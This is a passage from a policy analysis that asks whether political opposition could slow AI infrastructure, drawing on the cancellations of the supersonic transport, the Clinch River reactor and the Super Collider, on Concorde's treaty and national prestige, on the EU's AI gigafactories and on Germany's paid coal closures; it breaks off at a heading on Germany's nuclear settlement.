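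A tally of blocked or delayed projects has different problems. The Jay project survived a moratorium in April, stopped in June because its operator left, and was revived in November, so whether it belongs in the tally depends on the month. Dollar totals can also mislead. The STAMP project grew from $6.3 billion to $19.4 billion in a year, which would roughly triple its contribution to a total even if opposition stayed the same. Many delays also have causes other than local opposition. Bloomberg reported in April that nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 could face delay or cancellation, with shortages of electrical equipment among the main obstacles.

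Even an accurate tally would not measure the effect on AI, because a company can build elsewhere. Suppose companies plan 100 campuses and local opposition blocks 20. If companies find other sites for 15 of those within a year, the country loses 5 percent of its planned campuses and gets another 15 percent late. New York's technology companies warned that a year's pause would send investment to other states.

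The effect of blocking a site also depends on whether companies are short of chips or of places with enough electricity. If chips are scarce, companies will install the ones they have at another campus, and a local ban will hardly reduce the total amount of computing. If suitable sites are scarce, each refusal is a bigger setback, and simultaneous pauses in several large states could slow the whole industry.

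New York will provide a useful test when its review ends, probably around July 2027. Hochul justified the pause by citing data centers' effects on bills, water and noise, so she would have little reason to extend it once the state had rules for all three. Stream could then apply for permits under those rules and build the same campus a year or so later.

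## Large technology programs cancelled after heavy spending

Congress has sometimes ended large technology programs after spending around $1 billion or more on them, even when powerful members' constituents stood to lose jobs. It stopped a supersonic airliner in 1971, a nuclear reactor in Tennessee in 1983 and a particle accelerator in Texas in 1993. But the airliner and the reactor survived for years after their economic case had weakened, so their defenders may have delayed cancellation.

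### The supersonic transport

President Kennedy proposed the supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963 to compete with Concorde, the airliner that Britain and France were developing. The government would pay most of the cost of two prototypes and recover it through a royalty on each plane sold. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966.

When Kennedy proposed the supersonic transport, he named three dangers that could justify stopping: technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, argue that all three had occurred by 1969. Boeing had given up its original wing design as too heavy, and the planned weight of the aircraft had more than doubled. After months of test flights over Oklahoma City, only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. President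 Nixon commissioned two reviews and continued the program even though both were unfavorable. Kennedy's conditions had little force because the program's supporters decided whether it had met them.

Most of the jobs were at Boeing in Seattle, with engine work at General Electric and subcontractors elsewhere. The Transportation Department sent every member of Congress a map of the subcontracts their state could expect. Opponents replied with a map by the economist George Eads, which showed that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in subcontracts.

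Washington State's senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, led the defense. They chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending, so they could trade favors for votes. After an easy win in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have won half of the other side's 19 votes if he had needed them.

That year William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom and ran it from his home. It had only about 4,000 members, but its maps of the areas that would hear regular booms appeared in many newspapers. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) cites an estimate that 65 million Americans could hear about ten booms a day. A company can move a data center to another county if the neighbors object, but an airline flying across the country could not route its planes around everyone. The government eventually said the plane would not fly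 supersonically over the United States, but opponents expected the airlines to press for exceptions.

By 1970 the Sierra Club and other national groups had joined the campaign. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith published statements against the plane. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin pointed out that Nixon wanted $290 million that year for an aircraft few people would use, while the government was spending $204 million on urban mass transit.

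The House narrowly approved money for the supersonic transport (SST) in May 1970, but the Senate rejected it in December by 52 votes to 41. The two chambers put off a final decision until March 1971. By then the country was in a recession, unemployment in Seattle had reached 14 percent, and the head of the AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, had endorsed the plane. The House nevertheless voted against it by 215 to 204. A new rule had put members' individual votes on record for the first time, and Heppenheimer reports that more than 85 percent of the public opposed the SST in polls.

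Before the Senate voted, Nixon tried to win over Margaret Chase Smith of Maine by writing to her that he was cancelling the closure of a naval shipyard on her state's border, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. She showed the letter to reporters. The Senate rejected the SST by 51 to 46. In May the House changed its mind and voted to revive the program, but the Senate refused, 58 to 37, and then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it (Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971)).

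The program had cost $864 million by then, according to a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The federal plan allowed $1.3 billion for the two prototypes, so about two-thirds of the money had gone. An editorial from the time, *Supersonic flight*, expected the total to reach about $1.1 billion once the government had settled its contracts. On these figures, the saving from cancellation was small:

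$1.3 billion − $1.1 billion = $200 million

Past spending did not save this program, even though it had made the program cheap to finish. Two prototypes would have been worth little unless Boeing could then sell the aircraft, and one of Nixon's review panels doubted that the plane could compete with ordinary jets.

An aide to Magnuson said the senators had tried everything, but that trading votes doesn't work once an issue has national attention. Primack and von Hippel think that noise and pollution made the SST a national issue, but that Congress dropped it mainly because there were better uses for the money. Expert testimony that the plane was premature and barely economic decided the outcome.

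### The Clinch River Breeder Reactor

A breeder reactor makes more plutonium fuel than it consumes. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program, expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run out. In 1974 it forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, but the actual figure was about 100, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009). Without a uranium shortage, there was little reason to pay for a breeder, which cost more to build than a conventional reactor.

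Soon after Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport, Nixon asked it for money to begin a demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The early estimate was $400 million, of which electric utilities promised $257 million, or 64 percent. By September 1983 the project had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). The utilities' commitment had grown only to $340 million, including interest, or about 8 percent of the new total, so taxpayers would have had to cover nearly all of the increase.

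The reactor's chief defender was Howard Baker of Tennessee, who became Senate majority leader in 1981. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, writes that most House members had received public works money for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor, and feared losing those projects if they changed sides. Such trades can give a program defenders in places where it employs nobody. Sokolski was a leading campaigner against the reactor, so his account of his opponents' methods may be unsympathetic.

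President Carter tried to stop the project in 1977, partly because plutonium can be used in bombs. He suspended its license application, but Congress kept paying for it. The managers could not build on the site, so they ordered components and put them in storage. By the end of 1982, most of the parts had been delivered or were on order.

The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1975) and its scorecards for 1977, 1982 and 1983 record four attempts to cut or cancel the project. Voteview records a fifth, House Vote 775 (1982).

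| Date | Chamber | For cutting or ending the project | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | House | 136 | 227 | 37% |
| 1977 | House | 162 | 246 | 40% |
| December 1982 | House | 217 | 196 | 53% |
| December 1982 | Senate | 48 | 49 | 49% |
| October 1983 | Senate | 56 | 40 | 58% |

The motions differed (the one in 1975, for example, would have removed only early construction money), but support clearly fell even as the project spent more.

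Further spending did not bring the reactor closer to completion, which undercut the usual defense of a half-finished project, that it will now be cheap to complete. In 1979 GAO warned that much of the $674 million spent by then might be wasted if Congress stopped funding the reactor. At the end of 1980 the project had spent about $1 billion and needed $2.2 billion more, according to a later GAO report. Less than three years and some $660 million later, it needed another $2.5 billion. Sokolski's graph of the official forecasts showed that the reactor was always about seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. Supporters did not answer this argument, though they had answered every earlier one that opponents placed in the Congressional Record.

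Stopping the reactor would have been cheap, at less than $50 million by a congressional estimate cited in the Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982). Sokolski, who wrote that paper, describes how he persuaded Heritage, a conservative think tank that had supported the reactor, to change its position. He asked its research director why the think tank was backing an enormous public works project in the home state of Baker, whom it disliked. Other conservative groups followed Heritage and joined environmentalists who had opposed the reactor for years. An executive at a company that built conventional reactors also helped Sokolski in private, because he thought the breeder's subsidies would end up nationalizing his industry.

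In 1983 the Energy Department proposed that private investors contribute $1 billion to the reactor. The Congressional Budget Office found that the plan's loan guarantees would only raise the final cost, and the Senate ended the project a few weeks later. Sokolski may overrate his own part in this, since the House had already turned against the reactor in 1982. But he reports that the 16 deciding votes came from former supporters, so the opposition had spread beyond its original base.

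### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to smash protons together in a 54-mile circular tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas, so that physicists could study the basic structure of matter. The promise of 15,000 jobs attracted local politicians, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. According to GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), the official cost estimate rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991. By 1993 it was close to $11 billion. The project had spent about $2 billion of that, including some $500 million from Texas, so the remaining cost of about $9 billion was more than the 1991 estimate for the whole project.

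The collider's defenders included the first President Bush, a Texan; the two Texas senators; and J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for its budget. President Clinton also supported it, though accounts differ on how hard he fought for it. Representatives Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, and Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, led the opposition. Boehlert called the project good science that the country could not afford. Some physicists also opposed it, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, who thought particle physics had little relevance to other sciences.

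In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. The collider's supporters kept its critics off the committee reconciling the House and Senate budgets, and the committee restored the money in full. This angered House members, who voted 282 to 143 in October to send their negotiators back with instructions to terminate the collider (American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993)). The committee gave in two days later. Clinton signed the bill, which redirected $640 million from that year's planned work to shutting the project down (Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993)).

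The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) lists several causes of the collider's cancellation, including rising costs, poor accounting, a lack of foreign money and pressure to cut the deficit. New members of Congress made a large difference. In a key vote, 81 of the 113 first-term representatives who took part opposed the collider. Many had promised to cut spending, and they had not been in Congress for the earlier bargains over the project.

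### Why the same jobs stopped being enough

| | Supersonic transport | Clinch River | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent before cancellation | $864 million | $1.66 billion | About $2 billion |
| Estimated cost to finish | About $440 million, for two prototypes | $2.5 billion | About $9 billion |
| Main location | Seattle | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Waxahachie, Texas |
| President in office | In favor | In favor | In favor |
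| Main opponents | Environmentalists, economists | Environmentalists, conservatives | Deficit cutters, some physicists |
| Decisive vote | Senate, 51–46 | Senate, 56–40 | House, 282–143 |

All three programs had concentrated benefits both in the years when Congress funded them and when it cancelled them. Seattle was at least as dependent on Boeing in 1971 as in 1967, and the Clinch River project was still based in Tennessee, so the location of the jobs can't explain why Congress changed its mind. The programs' costs, the arguments about them and their opponents had changed.

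Rising cost estimates seem to have hurt the reactor and the collider most. They gave critics a simple argument, and they meant that the remaining cost did not shrink as money was spent. Stopping a data center that is 80 percent complete and on budget is much harder to justify than stopping any of these programs was.

The original rationale also weakened. Concorde began to look like a commercial failure, and the expected uranium shortage never came. The collider is an exception, because few critics disputed the science. It shows that a tight budget can end a program even when the program would still do what its supporters promised.

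Competition for funds mattered in each debate, though the competing programs did not necessarily get the money. Funding for other areas of physics did not rise after Congress cancelled the collider, according to the American Physical Society's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*. Scientists who help to end one another's programs may therefore gain nothing.

Organized opposition was strongest when it crossed political lines. Friedman and Galbraith agreed on little besides opposing a program, and the same was true of Heritage and the environmental groups. Opposition to data centers today is similarly broad. However, the collider was cancelled without a mass movement against it, so a determined group of legislators can sometimes be enough.

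### Programs that survived

Famous cancellations are a misleading sample because programs that continue attract less attention. The House spared the space station by a single vote in the same week of June 1993 that it voted to end the collider (American Institute of Physics, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993). The station had many of the same problems, but it supported far more jobs in many more places. A spokesman for the collider said his project was big enough to be noticed but employed too few people across the country to survive.

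That comparison supports policy feedback theory, with two qualifications. The station won by only one vote, so almost any small advantage could have decided the outcome. It also had other attractions, such as human spaceflight, which voters understand more easily than particle physics. Chip factories are more like the collider in that most of the grant money goes to a few sites.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) compared six federal programs: the supersonic transport, the breeder reactor, communications satellites, the space shuttle, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They used budgets and recorded votes in Congress to study political support, and examined whether members whose districts received contracts were more likely to back a program. They judged that only the satellite program had clearly been worth its cost, and the government ended it early.

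Their explanation is about timing. At first, supporters can promise large benefits, and nobody knows which districts will get the work. By the time tests show whether the technology is worth having, the government has awarded contracts, and legislators whose districts hold them have a reason to ignore bad results. Managers also have an incentive to start building a large demonstration plant early, because construction creates more jobs than research. The Cato Institute summarizes the problem as politicians using technology programs, like other spending, to reward constituents. But six programs are too few to show how often this happens.

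Studies of larger samples give conflicting impressions of how long government bodies last. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. This comparison misses any organization created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) tracked agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended by 1997. Agencies were more at risk after political power changed hands. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, found that federal programs were also more vulnerable when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since the programs began.

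These studies cover agencies and programs of every size, so they don't show how likely a half-built reactor is to be cancelled. Termination is also hard to define, because research and the jobs it supports can continue after a reactor is cancelled. Cochran and colleagues report that after Clinch River closed, Argonne National Laboratory received funding for another breeder design for ten years. Congress ended that funding in 1994, but part of the research continued as the "actinide recycling project".

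### Ending a subsidy and prohibiting an activity

The three programs needed new public money every year, so their defenders had to win funding again each time. A president could not rescue them with a veto, because a veto can't create an appropriation. Clinton could have vetoed the bill that ended the collider, but it also funded energy and water programs across the country. The House forced the collider's end even though the project's supporters had at first controlled the negotiations with the Senate.

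Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) only had to persuade Congress to stop spending. Private companies pay for most AI investment and will continue unless a government stops them, so a slowdown would usually require Congress to pass a prohibition. Supporters would have to persuade both chambers to restrict businesses that earn revenue and have customers who want their products, and then get the president's signature or override a veto.

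Heppenheimer points out that Boeing was still free to build the SST with private money after Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Boeing couldn't, because the 747 had left it with more than $1 billion of debt and its banks would not lend it more. Technology companies today are in a much stronger financial position, and subsidies cover only a small part of the cost of what they are building. If Congress ended every AI subsidy, some projects would shrink or move, but most of the large ones would probably go ahead.

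The federal government's own AI spending is more like the historical cases. Congress can refuse to renew research grants or to buy computers for a national AI project, and the Commerce Department has already cancelled the awards for a national chip research center. Tax breaks are better protected because they continue without a yearly vote. The chip credit, however, has an expiration date.

Cost overruns would also help advocates of a slowdown less than the analogy suggests. Taxpayers paid for Clinch River's overruns, whereas shareholders lose most of the money when a company overspends on a data center. Voters have little reason to care about that loss unless the company seeks a bailout or the costs raise their electricity bills.

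In November 1970, sensing that the SST program would be defeated, Senators Magnuson and Jackson introduced a bill to ban sonic booms over land. It passed the Senate unanimously but died in the House. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed such a ban in 1972, after the program was cancelled, according to Primack and von Hippel. By then no American company had a supersonic airliner for the ban to affect. The senators' bill suggests that an industry's defenders may accept limits on how people use a technology if they think this will save it. AI companies might similarly accept rules on dangerous uses to avoid a cap on computing power. Such a cap would be easiest to pass before companies had built much that it would make unusable, and for AI that time has largely passed.

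## National prestige and state-backed AI projects

Britain and France finished Concorde even though their officials had concluded by early 1974 that it was not commercially viable. Jobs in Bristol and Toulouse were part of the reason, but jobs in Seattle had not saved Boeing's supersonic airliner three years earlier. Another reason was prestige, the standing that a country or its leader gains from a project. Leaders can lose prestige by stopping a project even if nobody loses work or money. Presidents and prime ministers now announce national AI projects in person, so they may find these projects hard to abandon for the same reason.

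### Why a leader might choose a wasteful project

In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Gilady compares some government spending to luxury shopping. Some people want a watch more because its high price impresses others, and economists call such products Veblen goods. Gilady argues that flashy space programs, and weapons that a country doesn't need and can't maintain, follow the same pattern.

Rising costs helped turn Congress against the Clinch River reactor and the Super Collider, but they may not turn sponsors against a project that is a Veblen good, valued partly because it is expensive. This kind of prestige depends on comparison with rivals. Concorde had no serious competitor for decades, while a national AI computer may look ordinary within two years, so its prestige may not protect it for long.

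*White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017), a corrected version of a 2005 article, argues that wasteful projects are a way to win elections, an explanation that doesn't rely on prestige. It defines a white elephant as a project that costs society more than it is worth. Ghana, for example, planned a shoe factory that would have sent hides more than 500 miles south to a tannery, the leather 200 miles back north and the shoes 200 miles south again. Journalists often blame such projects on rulers' megalomania.

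In their model, an incumbent can build a factory in the region of his or her own supporters before an election. Whoever wins then decides whether to keep it running. The winner receives its profit or bears its loss, and only the incumbent cares about incomes in that region. Suppose the factory's jobs are worth 3 to the incumbent:

| | Loss-making factory | Profitable factory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss | −2 | 2 |
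| Total value to the incumbent | −2 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Total value to the rival | −2 | 2 |
| Who would keep it running | Only the incumbent | Both |

Workers at the profitable factory keep their jobs whoever wins, so the factory gives them no reason to vote for the incumbent. Workers at the loss-making factory keep their jobs only if the incumbent wins. The incumbent could promise them cash instead, but they would not believe the promise, because the winner would rather keep the money after the election. The promise to run the factory is also credible only if the loss isn't too large, since even the incumbent would close a factory that lost 4.

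In this model, a white elephant closes as soon as the rival wins, whereas the subsidy in Coate and Morris's model lasts because firms have invested around it. Robinson and Torvik cite reports from the Dominican Republic that hundreds of projects stopped after a change of government. A national AI project could therefore help a leader win votes and still be easy for a successor to cancel.

A state-backed AI project that brings prestige mainly to one leader can be vulnerable after that leader leaves, because a successor may enjoy ending a rival's favorite. Prestige should protect a project for longer if stopping it would embarrass the whole country.

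### How Britain tried to leave Concorde

The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), which Britain and France signed in November 1962, commits the two countries to share the work, spending and sales revenue equally. Its seven short articles contain no terms for either country to leave. A draft from July 1962 covered only further studies, for which the British Treasury would allow £50,000.

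*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) combines a history based on government papers with recollections from people who worked on the project. A private secretary asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had negotiated much of the agreement, about its missing exit clause. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could start something so big with the French by assuming it would stop. A Foreign Office lawyer had heard that the omission was deliberate, because the British expected the French to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had first proposed a joint project to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it might find a shared one harder to cancel. FlightGlobal reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause, but the treaty contains no such clause, and a minister told Parliament only that it had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

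Britain wanted to leave the Concorde project. Johnman and Lynch's *A Treaty too Far?* (2002) describes how the Labour government that took office in October 1964, facing a large balance-of-payments deficit, tried to cancel several expensive, high-prestige projects. Within ten days, without first consulting the French, the government announced that it would cut "prestige projects" and wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, had learned of the plan the day before the cabinet approved it, and then had to go to Paris to explain it.

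The French did not agree to stop and could sue in the international court at The Hague. The British government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million. That was more than the whole development program had been expected to cost in 1962, when the estimate was £150 million to £170 million and Britain was to pay half. The treaty set no price for leaving, as Jenkins told Parliament (Hansard (1964)), so the damages were uncertain. In January 1965 the government backed down.

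Ministers kept reviewing Concorde every few months for the next decade. In March 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" from withdrawal at fifty-fifty, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). Tony Benn, the technology minister, reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were building the plane, half of them in Bristol, where he held his parliamentary seat. The cabinet put off a decision.

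By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved places in line for 74 aircraft, which the head of the British manufacturer called "phoney orders". Pan American dropped out in January 1973 and the market collapsed. Britain and France built 16 production aircraft, and only their own national airlines flew them in regular supersonic service. Owen puts the total public cost at over £1.7 billion, about ten times the 1962 estimate, though inflation accounted for part of the increase. That comes to:

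£1,700 million / 16 = about £106 million per aircraft

British Airways paid about £32 million each for its first five Concordes, and the government later let it write off the cost. With that help, Concorde made an operating profit for the airline. The aircraft flew until 2003.

### The treaty's effect and the effect of prestige

The same government cancelled three British military aircraft in early 1965. According to Jenkins, one of them, the TSR-2 bomber, was a much bigger cancellation than Concorde would have been, and was further along. The three projects employed people at some of the same companies as Concorde, but no foreign government could sue over them, so the treaty is the most likely reason Concorde survived 1965. The other cancellations may also have helped it, because Jenkins thought ending all four aircraft within six months would have been too much for the industry.

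*Perfidious Albion?* discusses Britain's withdrawal from the Airbus project in 1969. France was a partner in Airbus as well as Concorde, so partnership with France was not enough by itself to keep Britain in a project. But Airbus was at a much earlier stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Concorde's treaty.

Prestige had more influence on the decision to begin. Peter Baldwin, then a cabinet official, recalled that after an inconclusive discussion Macmillan said he would not let the French president, Charles de Gaulle, "do it alone". Baldwin called this a decision on national honor. Ministers also wanted to show that Britain belonged in Europe and to keep its aircraft industry among the world's leaders. These motives help explain why ministers signed a treaty with no exit clause, which then bound successors who didn't share those motives.

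The decision in 1974 is better evidence that prestige can keep a project going. In 1968, Benn and his French counterpart had agreed on what would count as a "fundamental change of circumstance", which could let the two countries stop together. By early 1974, a joint committee of officials had found such a change. The French also seemed less alarmed by cancellation than the British had expected. But according to Ken Binning, who ran the British side of the program, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing took 15 minutes in July to agree that honor required them to finish 16 aircraft.

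Even then, the two leaders may have had reasons besides honor to continue. Much of the money was already spent, unions in both countries were pressing their governments, and a French engineer on the program thought that over 90 percent of the French public opposed cancellation. "Honor" can also mean keeping promises to an ally, which has practical value when a government next wants a partner. The leaders also limited the cost by holding production to 16 aircraft, enough to spare both governments a public failure, rather than the 60 that the manufacturers had proposed building by the end of 1981.

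Jenkins came to believe that Britain could have arranged a "quiet funeral" for Concorde in 1964 if it had approached the French privately. He had heard strong hints, which he couldn't fully verify, that they too had doubts and would have given in. But Handel Davies, a British official close to his French counterparts, was certain at the time that the French would go to court. If Jenkins was right, the public announcement turned a bad investment into a test of national pride, and a government that wanted to end a joint AI project would do better to talk to its partners before telling the press.

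### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories are planned computing centers for training and running large AI models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU wants up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. The headline investment is €30 billion, but much less public money is committed:

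| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Headline investment | €30 billion |
| Maximum from the EU and its member states | €10 billion |
| Firm EU commitment | About €1 billion |
| Minimum that member states must add to match it | About €1 billion |

The EU has firmly committed about 3 percent of the headline figure, or 7 percent counting the minimum contribution from member states. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on a budget for the years after 2027 that the EU has not yet adopted.

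Governments promise to buy computing time from the EU's AI gigafactories once they are running, but will not pay for their construction. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). If member states match the EU, the public share could reach 34 percent of that cost. Private companies have to pay for construction up front, so they would bear most of the loss if a center were never finished.

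In her annual address in September 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, publicly committed herself to the plan for AI gigafactories, saying that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and calling the private sector's response "overwhelming". But on October 22, 2026, three weeks before the original deadline for bids, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that there were no bids and that the Commission had moved the deadline to December 3. Companies usually submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that they had lost interest.

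In November the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU (2026), again extended the deadline for one of the call's two parts, to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to approve their share of the money. The deadline for the other part stayed at December 3. After the extension, in mid-November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Under the original timetable, construction would begin in 2027.

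The gigafactories have no permanent workforce yet, and governments have sunk little money into them. If the Commission kept lowering its requirements to reach seven sites, jobs and sunk costs could not easily explain it. Prestige could explain it, but so could a real fear of depending on foreign suppliers.

### Projects that leaders shelved or reshaped

Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The previous Conservative government had announced the projects but, according to Labour, had not budgeted for them. Labour could blame the Conservatives, so the decision did it little political damage, though researchers and technology companies complained. In June 2025 Labour promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it could present as its own project.

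In 2025, South Korea's plan for a national AI computing center twice attracted no bidders, partly because the government wanted to own 51 percent. The government cut the public stake to below 30 percent, and a group led by Samsung SDS then bid. It gave up majority control to keep the project, as we would expect if it cared about having a national center, but it may also just have needed the computing power.

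The US Genesis Mission depends more on one leader. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, using the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. But an executive order can't appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. A successor could also drop the mission's name but keep using its computers, since the laboratories used AI before the order and would still need it.

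In all three cases, prestige seems to attach more to the announcement than to any particular machine. That makes it fairly easy to shrink a project without cancelling it. Leaders would probably find a slowdown harder if it visibly stopped a project they had launched than if it limited how anyone could use the computers.

### Telling prestige from other motives

Leaders usually give several reasons for a project at once. An Independent Institute review of Gilady's book quotes Trump saying in 2018 that a new Space Force would be good for jobs and also "great for the psyche of our country". Opponents also use the word prestige as an insult, so its appearance in a debate is weak evidence of leaders' motives.

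Dependence on foreign suppliers is a serious rival explanation to prestige for the gigafactories. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). A computing center in Europe would be easier to protect from a foreign government's orders. But the plan would only partly reduce dependence. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Large foreign technology companies may also be major customers, on terms that exempt some of their services from the sovereignty rules.

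The Commission may care more about having gigafactories than about independence, or it may have had no choice, since Europe has no comparable supplier of AI chips and a center without customers would fail. Commercial return is a weaker explanation for the public money. The Commission describes the centers as market-driven, but governments would not need to promise to buy so much of the computing time if investors were confident of a profit.

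Better evidence that prestige motivates a government would come from choices in which it conflicts with other motives. A government might pay extra for one record-breaking site when several smaller ones would provide the same computing power and be harder to attack. It might rush an opening to coincide with a summit, or keep a project after a cheaper and equally secure alternative appeared. Researchers could also compare similar projects after changes of leader. If new leaders cancelled projects their predecessors had launched in person more often than projects ministries had launched quietly, that would suggest the prestige belonged to the leader. Cabinet papers are more direct evidence, but governments often keep them closed for decades.

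Leaders may also overestimate the political damage from cancellation. Labour won reelection in 1966, a year after it cancelled the three military aircraft, and Nixon won 49 states in 1972, the year after Congress stopped the supersonic transport. These cases show that a leader can lose a famous national project and stay in office, but they don't prove that voters forgive cancellation, because many other issues decided those elections and Nixon had defended his project.

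A treaty is a stronger constraint than pride, and it could protect an AI slowdown as well as a project. If several governments agreed to cap AI training and left out an exit clause, a later government that wanted to leave would face some of the problems Labour faced in 1964. But Britain feared that a court might order it to pay damages. A government that left an AI treaty because it thought its security was at stake might ignore the court, and its partners would find it hard to calculate the damages.

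## Paying owners to close or idle their assets

When British ministers tried to leave Concorde in 1964, they did not know what leaving would cost. In a buyout, a government and an owner agree on the price in advance. In Coate and Morris's worked example, a firm would pay up to 10 to keep a subsidy that costs citizens 22. If citizens paid the firm 15 to give up the subsidy, both sides would gain, the firm by 5 and citizens by 7.

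A buyout is possible when the public gains more from closure than the owner loses, and when the owner believes the government will pay. The owner's price also depends on what will happen without a deal. If the firm saw a 40 percent chance that the government would end the subsidy anyway and pay nothing, it should accept much less than 10:

0.6 × 10 = 6

### Germany's lignite plants

In 2020 Germany passed a law to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038, including lignite, a soft brown coal that power stations burn close to the mine. It negotiated with the two companies that owned 90 percent of lignite capacity, and promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023). The Commission checks whether EU governments' payments to companies distort competition.

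RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (2023) reports that the company had closed five power plant units and stopped making briquettes by December 2023. RWE had not yet received any money because the Commission was still investigating. The law required the closures, so they don't prove that money persuaded RWE. However, RWE did promise not to sue as part of its contract with the government.

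In 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra payment. In return, it could run two older units for another 15 months during an energy crisis, when electricity prices were very high.

The Commission had doubted that the €2.6 billion was justified. By their closing dates, 14 of RWE's 16 installations would have no book value left, and the other two would have about €570 million between them. Most of the claim therefore had to be for lost future profits and the cost of restoring the mines early. Germany's first calculation assumed that the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years, although most dated from the 1960s and 1970s. It also used 2018 price forecasts that missed a sharp rise in the cost of carbon permits. Germany redid the calculation for nine units, and the Commission concluded that RWE's lost profits exceeded the payment, according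 to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023).

LEAG's terms are more cautious. Its payment is capped at €1.75 billion and covers fixed costs, including support for employees who have to change jobs, plus lost profits under an agreed formula (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*). Clean Energy Wire reports that the Commission found no overpayment, but LEAG's plants are due to close between 2028 and 2038, so it is too early to know whether they will.

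Germany also passed a law promising its coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038, about nine times what it promised the two companies. A commission with members from across politics, business and society had proposed the coal exit, and one of its aims was to protect jobs in these regions.

### Auctions for hard coal plants

Hard coal plants had many owners and could import their fuel, so Germany could make the owners compete in a reverse auction, where the buyer takes the lowest offers. Each owner stated the payment per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal. The federal grid regulator ranked the bids by their cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided and accepted the cheapest until it had enough capacity. Each winner received the amount it had bid.

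Suppose the owner of one plant asks for €60,000 per megawatt, and the plant emits 3,000 tonnes a year per megawatt. The owner of another asks for €50,000, and that plant emits 2,000 tonnes. The first bid works out at €20 per tonne of annual emissions and the second at €25, so the first wins even though it is higher per megawatt.

The legal maximum bid fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction to €89,000 in the last. From 2027 the government could close the remaining plants without compensation, so an owner who held out for more money risked getting nothing.

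In the first auction, in 2020, the government paid about €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts, or €66,000 per megawatt. The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which was five years old. RWE's lignite deal cost about €295,000 per megawatt. The gap is partly due to the mines and to lignite's low running costs, but RWE also had no competitor who could offer to close the same plants for less.

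### Germany's nuclear settlement

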